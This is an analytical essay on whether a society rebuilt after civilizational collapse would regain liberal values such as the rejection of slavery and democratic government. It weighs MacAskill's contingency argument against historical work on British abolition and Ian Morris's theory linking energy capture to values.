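# Would a civilization rebuilt after collapse regain liberal values?

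## The question and MacAskill's answer

Research on global catastrophes has mostly dealt with whether enough people would survive to continue the species, and whether their descendants would rebuild an industrial economy. A smaller, more recent body of work is about what those descendants would believe. The values at issue are liberal in the broad sense: the moral equality of persons, the rejection of slavery, individual freedom, toleration and democratic government. They are common today, at least as official doctrine, but were rare for most of recorded history. A society could in principle regain steel, electricity and antibiotics while keeping slaves and hereditary rulers. How likely this is depends on why liberal values spread and how much of them survivors would pass on.

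The pessimistic answer comes mainly from William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford and a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to help others. His book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, and 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers organization he cofounded, published a long interview with him to mark the release. The book defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of the present. If that view is right, a change in humanity's values that lasted for thousands of years would matter a great deal, whatever caused it.

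### Two kinds of recovery

Collapse here means a catastrophe that kills most people or destroys industrial society worldwide without causing extinction. Writers set the threshold anywhere from hundreds of millions of deaths to 90% of the world's population, so their estimates do not always concern the same event. The meaning of "recovery" is even less settled, and Arepo (2025) complains in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that the word has no standard definition. In this report, technological recovery means a return to roughly today's level of science, industry and wealth. Value regression means that a society recovers technologically but holds worse moral and political values than people held before the collapse.

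Aldred (2022), in *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, wrote the two parts as separate probabilities. The chance of getting back both technology and values is then a product:

P(both | collapse) = P(technological recovery | collapse) × P(values recover | technological recovery)

MacAskill estimated the probability of technological recovery but not of the recovery of values. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, the full notes he posted online, he put the probability of a catastrophe this century that kills billions at about 10 percent, and of one that returns the world to preindustrial technology at about 1 percent. He thought humanity would have a 95 percent or greater chance of recovering from a return to preindustrial technology with today's natural resources, but a chance below 90 percent if people had already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. In *Thinking of Tomorrow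 from Today*, a review of the book, Sillitto (2022) explained that these fuels matter because a collapse might destroy the knowledge survivors would need to go straight to renewable energy. MacAskill attached heavy caveats to all of these figures and expected to disagree with several of them by the time the book was in print.

Taken at face value, MacAskill's figures imply that the chance of a collapse this century from which industry never returns is no more than about 1 in 2,000. At least 95 of every 100 collapses this century would be followed by an advanced civilization of some kind. So even on these figures, most of the uncertainty about the long-run harm of a collapse is about what kind of civilization would follow.

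### Who had asked before

Nick Beckstead had raised the possibility seven years earlier in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a post explaining why the grantmaker Open Philanthropy worked on catastrophes short of extinction. He noted that democracy, religious toleration, the abolition of slavery and the advance of women's equality all belong to the last few centuries, and he knew of no other period with comparable gains. Economic historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, and Beckstead guessed that there was even less agreement on the causes of social progress. There are also no good precedents for the size of shock he had in mind, one that kills hundreds of millions of people or more. The Black Death may have killed between 17 and 45 percent of the world's people, but it struck before the rapid progress began. The world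 wars and the 1918 influenza each killed around 5 percent or fewer. He compared humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling without knowing how saplings work. If it loses 40 percent of its branches, that person cannot be confident that it will still become a redwood.

MacAskill argued that a catastrophe that fell hardest on open societies would leave authoritarian ones relatively stronger, and that a culture hostile to openness and toleration might take root permanently. Social progress could stall or reverse. He also listed considerations on the other side, for instance that a disaster might set back industry more than moral and scientific understanding, which would leave people wiser when they next reached dangerous technologies. He judged that these did not outweigh the dangers, but admitted that he had not fully explained why. His overall guess was still that the probability of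 full recovery was well above one half. Much of this is a fair argument from ignorance. It gives good reason not to rule out value regression, but almost no help in estimating its probability.

Aldred quotes a discussion of dystopias from *The Precipice* (2020), by MacAskill's colleague Toby Ord. Ord's examples include worlds that people want but that forever fail to recognize some serious injustice, and worlds that permanently adopt one fundamentalist religion. Ord was describing conditions in which a civilization might get stuck. Aldred found so little written about how a collapse would change the chance of this that he asked the readers of an online forum in July 2022, a month before MacAskill's book appeared.

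Aldred asked readers to imagine 100 worlds much like this one, in each of which 90 percent of the population dies and technology later recovers in full. He asked in how many of them the new civilization would have worse, similar or better values than the old one. His own answer was 50 worse, 20 similar and 30 better. One reader answered 69 worse, 30 the same and 1 better, another answered 55 better and 45 worse, and a third split the worlds evenly but admitted to having almost no idea. None of them gave a calculation, and MacAskill gave no figure for the recovery of values. If his 95 percent for technological recovery is combined with Aldred's 50 in 100 for values at least as good as before, the chance of regaining both is about 48 percent, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from the values.

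Aldred added that a world should count as "similar" if its values were worse for many thousands of years but it then rejoined the path humanity was on before the collapse. Under the definition of value regression given above, which applies to society at the time of its technological recovery, the same world counts as worse. The choice of date would matter little if bad values always wore off, but MacAskill doubts that they would. In the endnotes, he put the chance at more than 80 percent that, provided civilization survives long enough, some set of values eventually becomes so entrenched that it lasts indefinitely, an outcome he calls lock-in. If lock-in happened during a regression that would otherwise have been temporary, the worse values could last indefinitely.

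### From cultural evolution to a rerun of history

MacAskill's argument in *What We Owe the Future* starts from the claim that the principles of Darwinian evolution also describe how values spread. People hold different attitudes and pass them on to their peers and the next generation, and attitudes that suit their environment are passed on more often. He draws on research, going back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, that applies the mathematical models of evolutionary biology to culture.

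An attitude can spread easily without being morally good. Several sets of values may be equally stable once enough people share them, yet differ greatly in moral terms. MacAskill's example is eating meat. In the endnotes of What We Owe The Future, he cites household surveys from the late 1990s in which about 34 percent of Indians were vegetarian, compared with 3.6 percent of Brazilians. Other estimates give a smaller gap, but he thinks it very likely that a large one exists and that it has deep historical roots. If a different religion had come to dominate a continent, its people might now think differently about killing animals, and nothing in the technology of either country seems to be making their attitudes converge. Even where only one stable outcome exists, a culture may take a very long time to reach it.

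Values may therefore be what MacAskill calls contingent. Contingency is one of three factors in his method for weighing long-term effects. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, explains that the method multiplies how much an outcome matters by how long it lasts and by how contingent it was. An event is highly contingent if slightly different earlier events would have prevented it or delayed it for a very long time. *Jane Eyre* is an extreme case because nobody else would have written it. The extinction of the glyptodonts, giant armored mammals that died out about 12,000 years ago, is probably near the other extreme, because if one band of hunters had spared the last of them, another would have killed them.

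To judge where liberal values fall between the two, MacAskill imagines rerunning history many times from some earlier point, with chance events turning out differently, and counting how often a given outcome recurs. For slavery, he thinks it more likely than not that in somewhere between 10 and 90 of 100 reruns, "at least 1 percent of the world population would be enslaved" once the world reached today's level of technology.

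This claim is weaker than it may look. MacAskill is more than 50 percent confident that slavery's survival would be neither very rare nor nearly universal across reruns, so he would be right if it survived in only 10 of 100 reruns. The 1 percent threshold is also low by historical standards, since by the estimates he collects many agricultural societies held 10 to 20 percent of their people in slavery. It is not far above the present level either. One count he cites finds 40.3 million people, or about 0.5 percent of the world, in forced labor or forced marriage today, although he defines slavery differently. He also compares societies at the same level of technology rather than in the same calendar year, so a rerun that reached that level before abolishing slavery would count as slave-holding even if abolition came later. Historians disagree about whether the real history of abolition supports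 even this weaker claim.

### From the rerun to a collapse

A collapse differs from the reruns in the thought experiment because the people who live through it remember the earlier world, and some of that world's books and institutions will survive. The thought experiment applies to their descendants only to the extent that this inheritance is lost and later generations have to work out their morals and politics afresh. If it were lost completely, the new civilization would in effect be another of the 100 reruns.

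MacAskill did not spell out this connection where one would expect it in the book. His discussion of contingency is about how the present came about, and his discussion of collapse, according to Arepo, covers only whether the survivors would reindustrialize. He came closer when writing about technological stagnation. Sillitto quotes him as expecting that in a stagnant world, where critical thinking was no longer an advantage, culture would come to favor "hierarchy and conformity". But he attributed this decline in values to an end to growth, and a society rebuilding its industry would presumably be growing fast.

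He made the connection explicitly three years later in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, August 2025), an essay on what people can do now to improve the long-run future. He gives two ways in which a catastrophe that killed billions, but not everyone, could do lasting damage. First, it might destroy existing democracies. He writes that the present extent of democracy seems to him "fairly contingent, and higher than we should expect given a reroll of history", so a world that lost its democracies would be less likely to have democratic government later. Second, he expects the culture that followed to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and morally open-minded.

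The two claims are independent. MacAskill's claim about democracy depends on what would happen if history were rerun, and it fails if democracy tends to come back wherever a society grows rich and educated. His claim about trust and open-mindedness is about how disaster changes people, and it could be true even if liberal values had been bound to arise. He offers both as impressions and gives little argument for either. There is evidence on how war and disaster affect trust, and on which countries would survive best, but it belongs to the question of what survivors would pass on.

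### Different values or worse ones

The argument has a gap. If values are contingent, we should expect a rebuilt civilization to have different ones, but we should expect worse ones only if today's are better than those an average rerun of history would produce. Someone who rolls a two on a die and rolls again will probably get a different number, and more likely than not a higher one. MacAskill therefore needs a second premise, that today's values are better than average. When he describes democracy as "higher than we should expect", he in effect asserts this premise for one liberal value.

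History gives that premise some support. For thousands of years, most large societies kept slaves and almost none were democracies. Even in the early nineteenth century, less than 1 percent of people lived in a democracy, according to the data MacAskill uses. But the relevant reruns are those that have reached today's level of technology, which ancient Rome had not. If industry and education push people toward liberal views, we would expect most societies before 1800 to be illiberal, and their record tells us very little about how an industrial rerun would turn out.

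A better argument compares the present with other ways the last few centuries might have gone. In the discussion under Aldred's question, a commenter called Jack_S argued that other powers, such as the Qing, Ottoman, Japanese, Soviet or Nazi empires, could easily have dominated the period in which the world modernized, and that several of those outcomes would have made much worse moral philosophies dominant. Jack_S also suggested, without full confidence, that the present ranks in roughly the top tenth of possible outcomes. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, saw no reason to think this history better than most, since a world led by other empires might have adopted more equal economic arrangements, or vegetarianism, sooner. They disagree partly about which values to count. The present may well do poorly if the treatment of animals is included, but the case that it is above average is stronger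 if only the liberal values defined at the start count, because the powers Jack_S listed were mostly hostile to them.

MacAskill's view of moral progress leaves open how much better today's world is than the average rerun. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the present might just be lucky, in which case more time would bring regression to the mean. MacAskill answered that moral progress is not a random walk, because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, but he thought that influence was weak. Arguments against slavery would be available in every rerun, so the more they influence people, the better the average rerun would be and the less today's world would stand out. A world that stands out may still not be good. In the endnotes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill puts the expected value of civilization's future at less than 1 percent of the best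 that humanity could feasibly achieve.

OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, raises two difficulties with judging the premise from inside modern culture. One is that every culture approves of its own values. The Romans probably believed they had made moral progress too, so modern people's approval of modern values is almost worthless as evidence. OscarD nevertheless thinks the direct case for moral progress is strong enough to overcome this. That seems right for slavery, which can be judged by what enslaved people themselves wanted rather than by modern taste. It is less clear for values such as individualism.

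The other difficulty is a selection effect. People in a world without democracies would hardly think to ask how often democracy arises, so those who do ask probably live in an unusually democratic history. OscarD is unsure whether this reasoning works. If it does, it doesn't help MacAskill's opponents. One democratic history would ordinarily be some evidence that histories tend to become democratic. But if only people in democratic histories ask the question, they will observe democracy however rare it is, so their observation isn't evidence that it is common. That would leave us not knowing how democratic the average history is, which isn't enough for MacAskill's argument either.

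OscarD accepts much of the premise and agrees that a rebuilt world would probably be less democratic than today's. OscarD expects values in general to fall only partway back to the average, because survivors would pass on much of what they believed, such as that slavery is wrong. On balance, OscarD expects the rebuilt world's values to be about as good as today's, but is very uncertain.

A small calculation shows how these judgments fit together. The numbers are invented for illustration and measure nothing. Score today's values at 70 out of 100 and those of the average rerun, at the same level of technology, at 40. Let *w* be the share of today's values that the rebuilt civilization inherits, and suppose that the rest comes out as it would in an average rerun. The expected score is then

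*w* × 70 + (1 − *w*) × 40

If survivors hand down little, with *w* = 0.2, the result is 14 + 32 = 46. If they hand down most of it, with *w* = 0.8, the result is 56 + 8 = 64. Any *w* below 1 gives a result below 70, but a loss of 24 points would mean a different kind of society, while a loss of 6 might be hard to notice. These figures are averages. Individual reruns would be scattered around 40, and some would score higher than the present, which is how Aldred could expect worse values in 50 worlds but better ones in 30.

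Those who think that industrial societies tend toward liberal values from any starting point dispute the 40. Raising it to 65 gives a total of 66, even with the badly damaged inheritance of *w* = 0.2. Others can accept the 40 but dispute *w*, because they think survivors would carry their values through a collapse. The formula leaves out MacAskill's prediction of a less trusting and less open-minded culture. If that prediction is correct, the catastrophe itself lowers the total further, however high the other two numbers are.

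## Was the abolition of slavery contingent?

MacAskill's main evidence that liberal values were not bound to arise is the history of abolition. This is a difficult example to argue from, because no country now permits slavery and many people find it hard to believe that a rich, educated society could have kept it. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who interviewed the historian MacAskill relies on most, noted that this was among the parts of MacAskill's book that reviewers disputed most often.

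Slaves made up around a third of the population in ancient Athens and as much as a third in Korea during the second millennium, according to estimates cited in the endnotes to William MacAskill's What We Owe The Future. The endnotes also quote the writer Adam Hochschild, who says that well over three quarters of the world's people were in some kind of bondage at the end of the eighteenth century, though he counts serfs and MacAskill does not. Britain was an unlikely place for this to change. According to Mother Jones' *Against All Odds* (2004), some half a million slaves were growing sugar in Britain's West Indian colonies, British ships dominated the slave trade, and the Church of England owned one of the most prosperous plantations on Barbados.

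Rulers had abolished or restricted slavery before, usually to strengthen their position. In AD 17 Wang Mang, a minister who had usurped power in China, abolished it to weaken the great landowning families. The Mughal emperor Akbar freed slaves in the sixteenth century, apparently because slavery reduced the number of taxpayers and gave his officers private followings. China's Yongzheng Emperor reduced several kinds of unfreedom between 1723 and 1730, again to curb the nobility. But in China slavery kept returning under new dynasties. Population registers from Liaodong province in 1626 listed more than two million slaves, when the common population was probably under six million. China did not abolish slavery for good until 1909. MacAskill concludes that there was no long trend toward abolition for Britain to complete.

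### From a few Quakers to an act of Parliament

The British abolitionist campaign grew out of a dispute among Quakers, a Protestant sect hostile to violence and uneasy about wealth. Many Quakers owned slaves. But the sect had no fixed theology and so left more room for dissenters than other churches did, as the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk.

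One of those dissenters was Benjamin Lay, who kept a shop in Barbados. At first he whipped some of the starving slaves who stole from it. Out of guilt, he then asked them about their lives, and he became a relentless opponent of slavery who tried to shame other Quakers with public stunts, one involving a bladder of fake blood. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker of the next generation, made the case to people outside the sect. He sent pamphlets and books throughout the North American colonies and England, and Brown told 80,000 Hours that they became the template for most antislavery writing for two decades.

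Benezet's opportunity came with the quarrel that led to the American Revolution. When the colonists invoked natural rights against Parliament, he and other Quakers asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone, according to Brown. But the exchange led people to blame someone for slavery, which they had previously accepted as how the world worked, and it made opposing slavery a sign of virtue. In 1787 campaigners in London founded a society against the slave trade, with the young Thomas Clarkson as its most committed organizer. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

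### The economic explanation

If slavery ended because it was no longer profitable, the Quakers hardly mattered, and almost any industrializing society would have given it up. The historian Eric Williams made the case for this economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that American independence had reduced Britain's commitment to its Caribbean plantations, that free-trade ideas were gaining ground, and that by 1806 the colonies were producing more sugar than they could sell.

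Seymour Drescher attacked the argument in *Econocide* (1977), and most specialists now reject the argument's account of why abolition happened. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Drescher found that Britain, with less than a tenth of continental Europe's population, was consuming four fifths as much sugar as the whole continent. The wider slave trade was not dying out either. MacAskill points out that slave ships carried more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s.

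Emancipation was expensive too. British consumers paid 48 percent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery, according to figures in the endnotes to William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. Michael Taylor's *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (2020) records that the 1833 act also gave the planters £20 million in compensation. That was about 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending, by MacAskill's figures.

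From 1807 to 1867, Britain spent almost 2 percent of its national income a year on suppressing other countries' slave trades. At the campaign's height around 1850, more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on antislavery patrol, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed its own law against it in 1850.

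The sugar figures for 1805–1806 count directly against Williams, because they show that the industry was flourishing just before Parliament cut off its supply of labor. The later price rise is weaker evidence about motives. Abolitionists had argued that free workers might produce more than slaves, so a member of Parliament who believed them could have voted for emancipation expecting no economic loss. Planters had replied that nothing would get done, and Brown thinks they turned out to be largely right. Brown also concedes that slavery had become less profitable in some colonies, notably Barbados.

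Williams's critics refuted only part of his argument. The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), explains that research in the 1970s disproved the claim of declining profits, while the claim about free-market ideology lasted longer. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, accuses MacAskill of using Williams as a straw man. It points out that MacAskill counts Robin Blackburn, a Marxist historian of slavery, among Williams's opponents, although Blackburn called his own findings consistent with a strong version of the Williams thesis. Much of this disagreement may arise because Williams had two theses. The first was that profits from slavery helped to pay for industrialization, and the second was that industrial capitalism then destroyed slavery. A historian can accept the first and reject the second, and only the second matters here.

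### How it might have gone otherwise

Showing that economics did not force abolition does not show how easily abolition could have failed. On this question MacAskill relies mostly on Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) called the British movement a "historical accident". MacAskill reports in the endnotes to *What We Owe The Future* that Brown later withdrew the word "accident" in conversation with him, saying that abolition had many causes and was not a random event. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because an event can have many causes and still depend on circumstances that might easily have been different.

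Brown considers Britain's loss of America the decisive circumstance. If Britain had narrowly avoided the war and kept its colonies, he argues, few people in authority would have wanted to provoke the planters. Slaveholders in the American South and the Caribbean would have formed one larger lobby, and some might have considered an alliance with a rival European power. They could have told the northern colonies that an attack on slaveholders threatened the rights of every colony. Even people who hated slavery might have thought the subject too dangerous to raise. Brown told Asterisk that the colonists had already reacted badly to the Tea Act, even though it lowered the duty on tea.

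This story is plausible for the 1780s, but it covers little of the united empire's nineteenth century, when another occasion for abolition might have arisen. Brown himself thinks some northern colonies, particularly Massachusetts, might have outlawed slaveholding on their own.

He has also given different answers on how unlikely abolition was. He told 80,000 Hours that, given where the world stood in the eighteenth century, the changes of the nineteenth were "very unlikely". He told Asterisk that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, but added, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". These answers are easier to reconcile if they refer to different steps toward abolition. He is most surprised that a movement arose at all. Once it existed, campaigners raised the issue in every generation, and some legislative attack on slavery became far more likely. He says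 in both interviews that nobody can know what would have happened without the movement.

Michael Taylor's book *The Interest* is about the British defenders of slavery. In passages that MacAskill quotes in the endnotes, Taylor argues that after 1807, defending slavery remained a "tenable, popular position" among British conservatives until the early 1830s. Around that time, the Tory party collapsed, a reform of the franchise produced a House of Commons sympathetic to abolition, antislavery societies kept up their pressure, and a rebellion in Jamaica convinced many Britons that slavery could not last. Two leading campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, were dead by 1838, and Taylor suggests that the cause might have stalled if it had not succeeded by then. In 1824 the abolitionist Fowell Buxton reportedly said he would be satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

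Taylor told MacAskill that he had a delay of decades in mind. There are reasons to doubt that it would have been much longer. In 1814 campaigners gathered about 750,000 signatures in little more than a month, from roughly one British adult in eight. Signing required almost no sacrifice, as Brown observes, because so few of the signers owned slaves. The main obstacle was Parliament, which became accountable to a growing share of the public over the following century.

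### Industry and moral progress

Even if Parliament acted for moral reasons, industrialization might have ended slavery later anyway. MacAskill accepts that machines could have reduced the share of people in slavery, but not that they would have ended slavery. Sugar cane and cotton were slow to mechanize, and machine harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War. Many people were enslaved for domestic service or sexual exploitation, which factories did not replace. In ancient Greece, slaves also worked in banking, the civil service and the management of workshops. Brown knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. People also kept slaves for display and domination, and those motives do not disappear when an economy modernizes.

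MacAskill's most striking example is Nazi Germany, an advanced industrial economy that used about eleven million forced laborers during the Second World War. Three quarters of them were civilians, and at the peak forced laborers made up about a quarter of the workforce. In the Soviet Union, the labor camps held six million people in 1946, or 8 percent of the working population. These cases show that an industrial economy can use forced labor on a large scale, but they leave open whether it can do so for long. The German system grew up in wartime and ended within a few years, and the Soviet one shrank in the 1950s. But the German system ended because Germany lost the war, so its short life does not show that it would have collapsed by itself.

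Alternatively, moral progress may have been leading toward abolition anyway. In England and France, serfdom had replaced slavery by the end of the twelfth century, and free labor replaced serfdom after the Black Death. MacAskill answers that the same countries then enslaved Africans on a massive scale, and that serfdom became harsher in parts of Eastern Europe after the Black Death.

He takes more seriously the historian David Eltis's view that, once people believed in equal rights, consistency pushed them toward abolition. But he replies that societies can tolerate inconsistency for a very long time. Brown similarly points out that European thinkers had known the idea of natural rights for centuries without applying it to enslaved Africans. MacAskill says that independent antislavery movements in several countries would be strong evidence for Eltis's view, but he does not find them. French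 philosophers denounced slavery, but a visit to Clarkson in London inspired the founder of the French abolitionist society. France abolished slavery in only some of its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it eight years later.

The problem with this test is that, by MacAskill's own account, abolition happened essentially once, in a wave that began in Britain. Britain was the most powerful country in the world for much of the nineteenth century, and it used treaties, bribes and warships to press other governments to follow. A country that might have turned against slavery by itself in 1880 or 1930 never had the chance. Brown says that no country abolished slavery without British example or force, but we would expect roughly that whether or not other countries would eventually have abolished it on their own. Haiti is also a large exception to Brown's claim, since its slaves began their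 revolution in 1791, sixteen years before Parliament banned even the slave trade.

### Revolution, war and the enslaved

The most common complaint about MacAskill's history centers on Haiti. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that the book attributes the end of slavery to moral change and gives little attention to revolution, war and the buying off of slaveowners. The book does not mention Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the Haitian Revolution, or Abraham Lincoln, and Schliesser does not recall any mention of the American Civil War. *What We Owe the Past* likewise finds that MacAskill mentions the resistance of enslaved people only in passing. It adds that he leaves out the politics of his hero, Lay, whose attack on slavery was, according to Lay's biographer, part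 of a wider rejection of market values.

MacAskill anticipated some of this. In a passage Schliesser quotes, MacAskill says that enslaved people have resisted throughout history, so their resistance cannot explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and not in any earlier slave society. In an endnote to What We Owe The Future, he also credits the Haitian Revolution, the Demerara rebellion of 1823 and the Jamaican rebellion of 1831 with important roles in advancing the British abolitionist cause.

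The reply is logically sound, because something that is always present cannot explain a change. But revolts on the scale of Haiti's were not always present, and no earlier one had lasting success. Steady resistance also matters more to the question of inevitability than MacAskill allows. If enslaved people fight back in every rerun of history, slavery is always expensive and dangerous to maintain, and sooner or later a revolt may succeed. Yet wars and revolutions depend partly on chance, and American emancipation depended on the outcome of a war. Considering the violence therefore does not settle whether abolition was contingent, though it does make it harder to believe that abolition depended entirely on a few Quakers.

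Wyman-McCarthy also notes that Brown, MacAskill's main source, emphasizes the contingency of the moment, the unusual years after Britain lost America, whereas MacAskill emphasizes the choices of activists. MacAskill uses the abolitionists as a model for people who want to change values today, and keeps a print of Lay beside his monitor. Someone looking for encouragement has a reason to prefer a history in which a few committed people made the difference. But Brown, who began his research determined not to write about heroes, also ended up persuaded that individuals had mattered, Clarkson above all. He thinks that Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six.

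### Late or never

Kelsey Piper, who reviewed *What We Owe the Future* for Asterisk, accepts most of this history but doubts that it supports MacAskill's argument. Without the campaign, she writes, slavery could have lasted until someone equally determined came along in an equally favorable political climate, which might have taken decades or even centuries. That would have been a catastrophe for the people enslaved in the meantime. But MacAskill's book is about effects that last many thousands of years, and a delay of a century or two is short on that scale.

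Her objection shows that "contingent" can mean three things here: that the British campaign might never have happened, that abolition might have come much later, or that it might never have come. The evidence for the first two is good, and includes Taylor's work on 1833 and the slow spread of abolition elsewhere. Ethiopia, where an estimated 20 percent of people were still enslaved in the 1930s, abolished slavery in 1942, Saudi Arabia and Yemen did so in 1962, and Mauritania in 1980. There is almost no evidence either way on whether abolition might never have come. MacAskill himself suggests only that abolition could be contingent "on the scale of centuries or even millennia".

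The argument about rebuilt societies requires slavery, or something as bad, to last only until technology returns to today's level. The delay Taylor has in mind would be too short even for that. If Parliament had waited until 1894, when Buxton's seventy years ran out, abolition would still have had more than a century to spread before the world reached its present technology. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, but it could still have ended before the world reached that level. To survive into the present, British slavery would have had to last nearly two centuries longer than it did, and neither historian offers evidence for a delay that long.

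The margin could be narrower after a collapse. If survivors used old books to rebuild in fifty years what first took two hundred, an antislavery movement delayed by a few decades would arrive after the recovery. Other liberal values might also come late. Brown thinks the campaign against slavery made the nineteenth-century women's rights movement far more likely, although he expects there would have been some movement toward equality without the campaign.

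So the history of abolition supports MacAskill up to a point. A wealthy, commercial, increasingly industrial country held slaves at great profit, and its decision to stop depended on politics that might have gone differently. But this history cannot show how another century or two of factories, schools and wider voting rights would have affected slavery if the campaign of the 1780s had never begun. Answering that question requires evidence on how industrial societies change people's values in general.

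## The view that industrial societies tend towards liberal values

Some theorists think factories, cheap energy and mass education push any society toward liberal values. If they are right, slavery would have ended without the Quakers, and a society that rebuilt its industry would abandon slavery again. The most ambitious of these theories comes from the Stanford historian and archaeologist Ian Morris. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that the way a society gets its energy limits which social arrangements can succeed, and that people come to believe in the arrangements that do.

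### Three ways of capturing energy

People need about 2,000 kilocalories a day to stay alive, as Morris points out in *Prosperity in the very long run*, and they can spend any surplus on whatever they value. *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Kasabov's review of Morris's book of the same title, gives Morris's figures for the energy people capture in each of three stages of history.

| Stage | Kilocalories per person per day | Typical values |
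|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 4,000–5,000 | Equality of wealth and power; violence between individuals often acceptable |
| Farmers | 10,000–30,000 | Hierarchy of rank, wealth and sex; less private violence |
| Fossil-fuel users | up to 230,000 | Political and sexual equality; some tolerance of unequal wealth; little tolerance of violence |

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an extract from another review, puts the top of the foragers' range at 8,000, which makes no difference to the argument.

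In the interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris says that the way a society gets its energy changes the advantages and disadvantages of each choice it could make, but does not dictate what the society is like. Foragers have to keep moving, so nobody can pile up possessions, and a band gains little from a powerful chief. Farmers stay in one place and need irrigation, roads and ports, and historically the societies that organized these from the top down did best. A rich farmer also had more land than one family could work, but the harvest left too little surplus to pay wages that would attract free workers, so it was cheaper to make people work by threatening them. Over time people came to regard this as proper, and Aristotle could argue that some people were slaves by nature.

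Fossil fuels changed which policies made a country richer. A country that let women into the workforce could double its supply of labor, and one that gave the newly rich a say in government could make better use of their money. These policies could spread without anyone foreseeing their benefits, because countries that made profitable choices grew strong, and others copied them or fell behind.

Wiblin suggested that this pressure has weakened, since Australia would become poorer if it barred women from working, but nobody would invade. Morris disagreed because he thought people compare themselves with their neighbors and judge what works. If Morris is right, isolated communities would feel less pressure to change after a collapse, at least until they met richer ones.

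The best evidence for the theory comes from its two earlier stages, foraging and farming, because each provides several largely independent cases. Foragers in many places independently came to dislike bosses. Farmers on different continents, with little or no contact, developed similar ideas about kings, women and forced labor.

### Athens and the problem of slavery

The classicist Richard Seaford, one of four commentators in the book, objected that classical Athens was a farming society with democratic values. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, quotes Seaford's complaint that Athens "cannot be marginalized" as a mere qualification to the model. Morris answers that every scholar simplifies and the only question is how much. He also argues that trading cities such as Athens and Venice drew in extra energy by sea and so acquired modern values early.

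In *Fueling Value Change*, Ranalli (2016) finds Morris's account unconvincing because it never explains how spices from the East would make Venetians more egalitarian. Ranalli thinks commerce is the better explanation, because merchants benefit from personal initiative, social mobility and laws that bind the powerful, however much energy their city consumes. If Ranalli is right, a rebuilt society's values would depend more on whether it lived by trade than on how much coal it burned.

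Ranalli also denies that farming societies needed slavery, since many did without it. If each extra worker adds little to the harvest, a landowner has reason to employ fewer people. Ranalli sees slavery as a relationship of power that economics alone cannot explain. If slavery did not arise from scarce energy, a rebuilt society may keep it even when energy is abundant. Forced labor in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union is hard to explain on Morris's account unless one treats both countries as failed experiments.

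### If the fuel were gone

The novelist Margaret Atwood, another of the commentators, devoted her reply to human values after the collapse of civilization. She had already described such a collapse in a 2009 essay for *Die Zeit*, part of which appears in Afflictor's *Open A Can Of Dog Food, Eat It, Then Eat The Dog*. If oil vanished overnight, she wrote, food would stop reaching the cities and the word "I" would replace "we", except in places with exceptional organization and leadership. This is a plausible account of the first weeks, but it is little help in predicting what people would believe a century later, which is what Morris's theory is about.

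Morris himself expects survivors to do better than that. In passages that Kasabov quotes, Morris doubts that a slow collapse would return people to foraging, because many would still know how to farm or build a radio, and some books would survive. He imagines a hybrid economy that would resemble the early twentieth century AD in some ways and the twentieth century BC in others. After Rome fell, people "adjusted their values to the messy new realities", and he guesses that survivors of a modern catastrophe would do the same.

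A more definite prediction can be inferred from Morris's theory, though he does not state it in this form. If people had used up the easily reached fossil fuels before the collapse and survivors found no substitute, energy capture would stay near the farmers' range, and the hierarchical values of farming societies would return and persist. This would not be value regression, because the society would not have recovered technologically. On Morris's theory, technology and liberal values should return together or not at all. Most of the risk would then be that technology does not recover, and MacAskill thinks its recovery is less than 90 percent likely without those fuels.

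Ranalli argues that a society running on nuclear power or renewables instead of fossil fuels could keep recognizably modern values. Ranalli adds that nuclear power might strengthen a state run by technical experts, while scattered renewables might weaken central control.

On Morris's theory, societies hold liberal values only as long as those values give them an advantage. He told Wiblin that nobody knows whether democracies will make the best use of this century's new technologies, such as green energy and artificial intelligence, and that many people in China expect authoritarian governments to do better. A civilization that recovered to today's level of development would face the same uncertainty.

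### Security and self-expression

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel also trace liberal values to economic development, but they emphasize people's sense of security. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they argue that people who grow up unsure of food and safety highly value order, conformity and loyalty to their own group. People who grow up taking survival for granted care more about choosing how to live, and they tolerate others who choose differently. Inglehart and Welzel call these priorities self-expression values.

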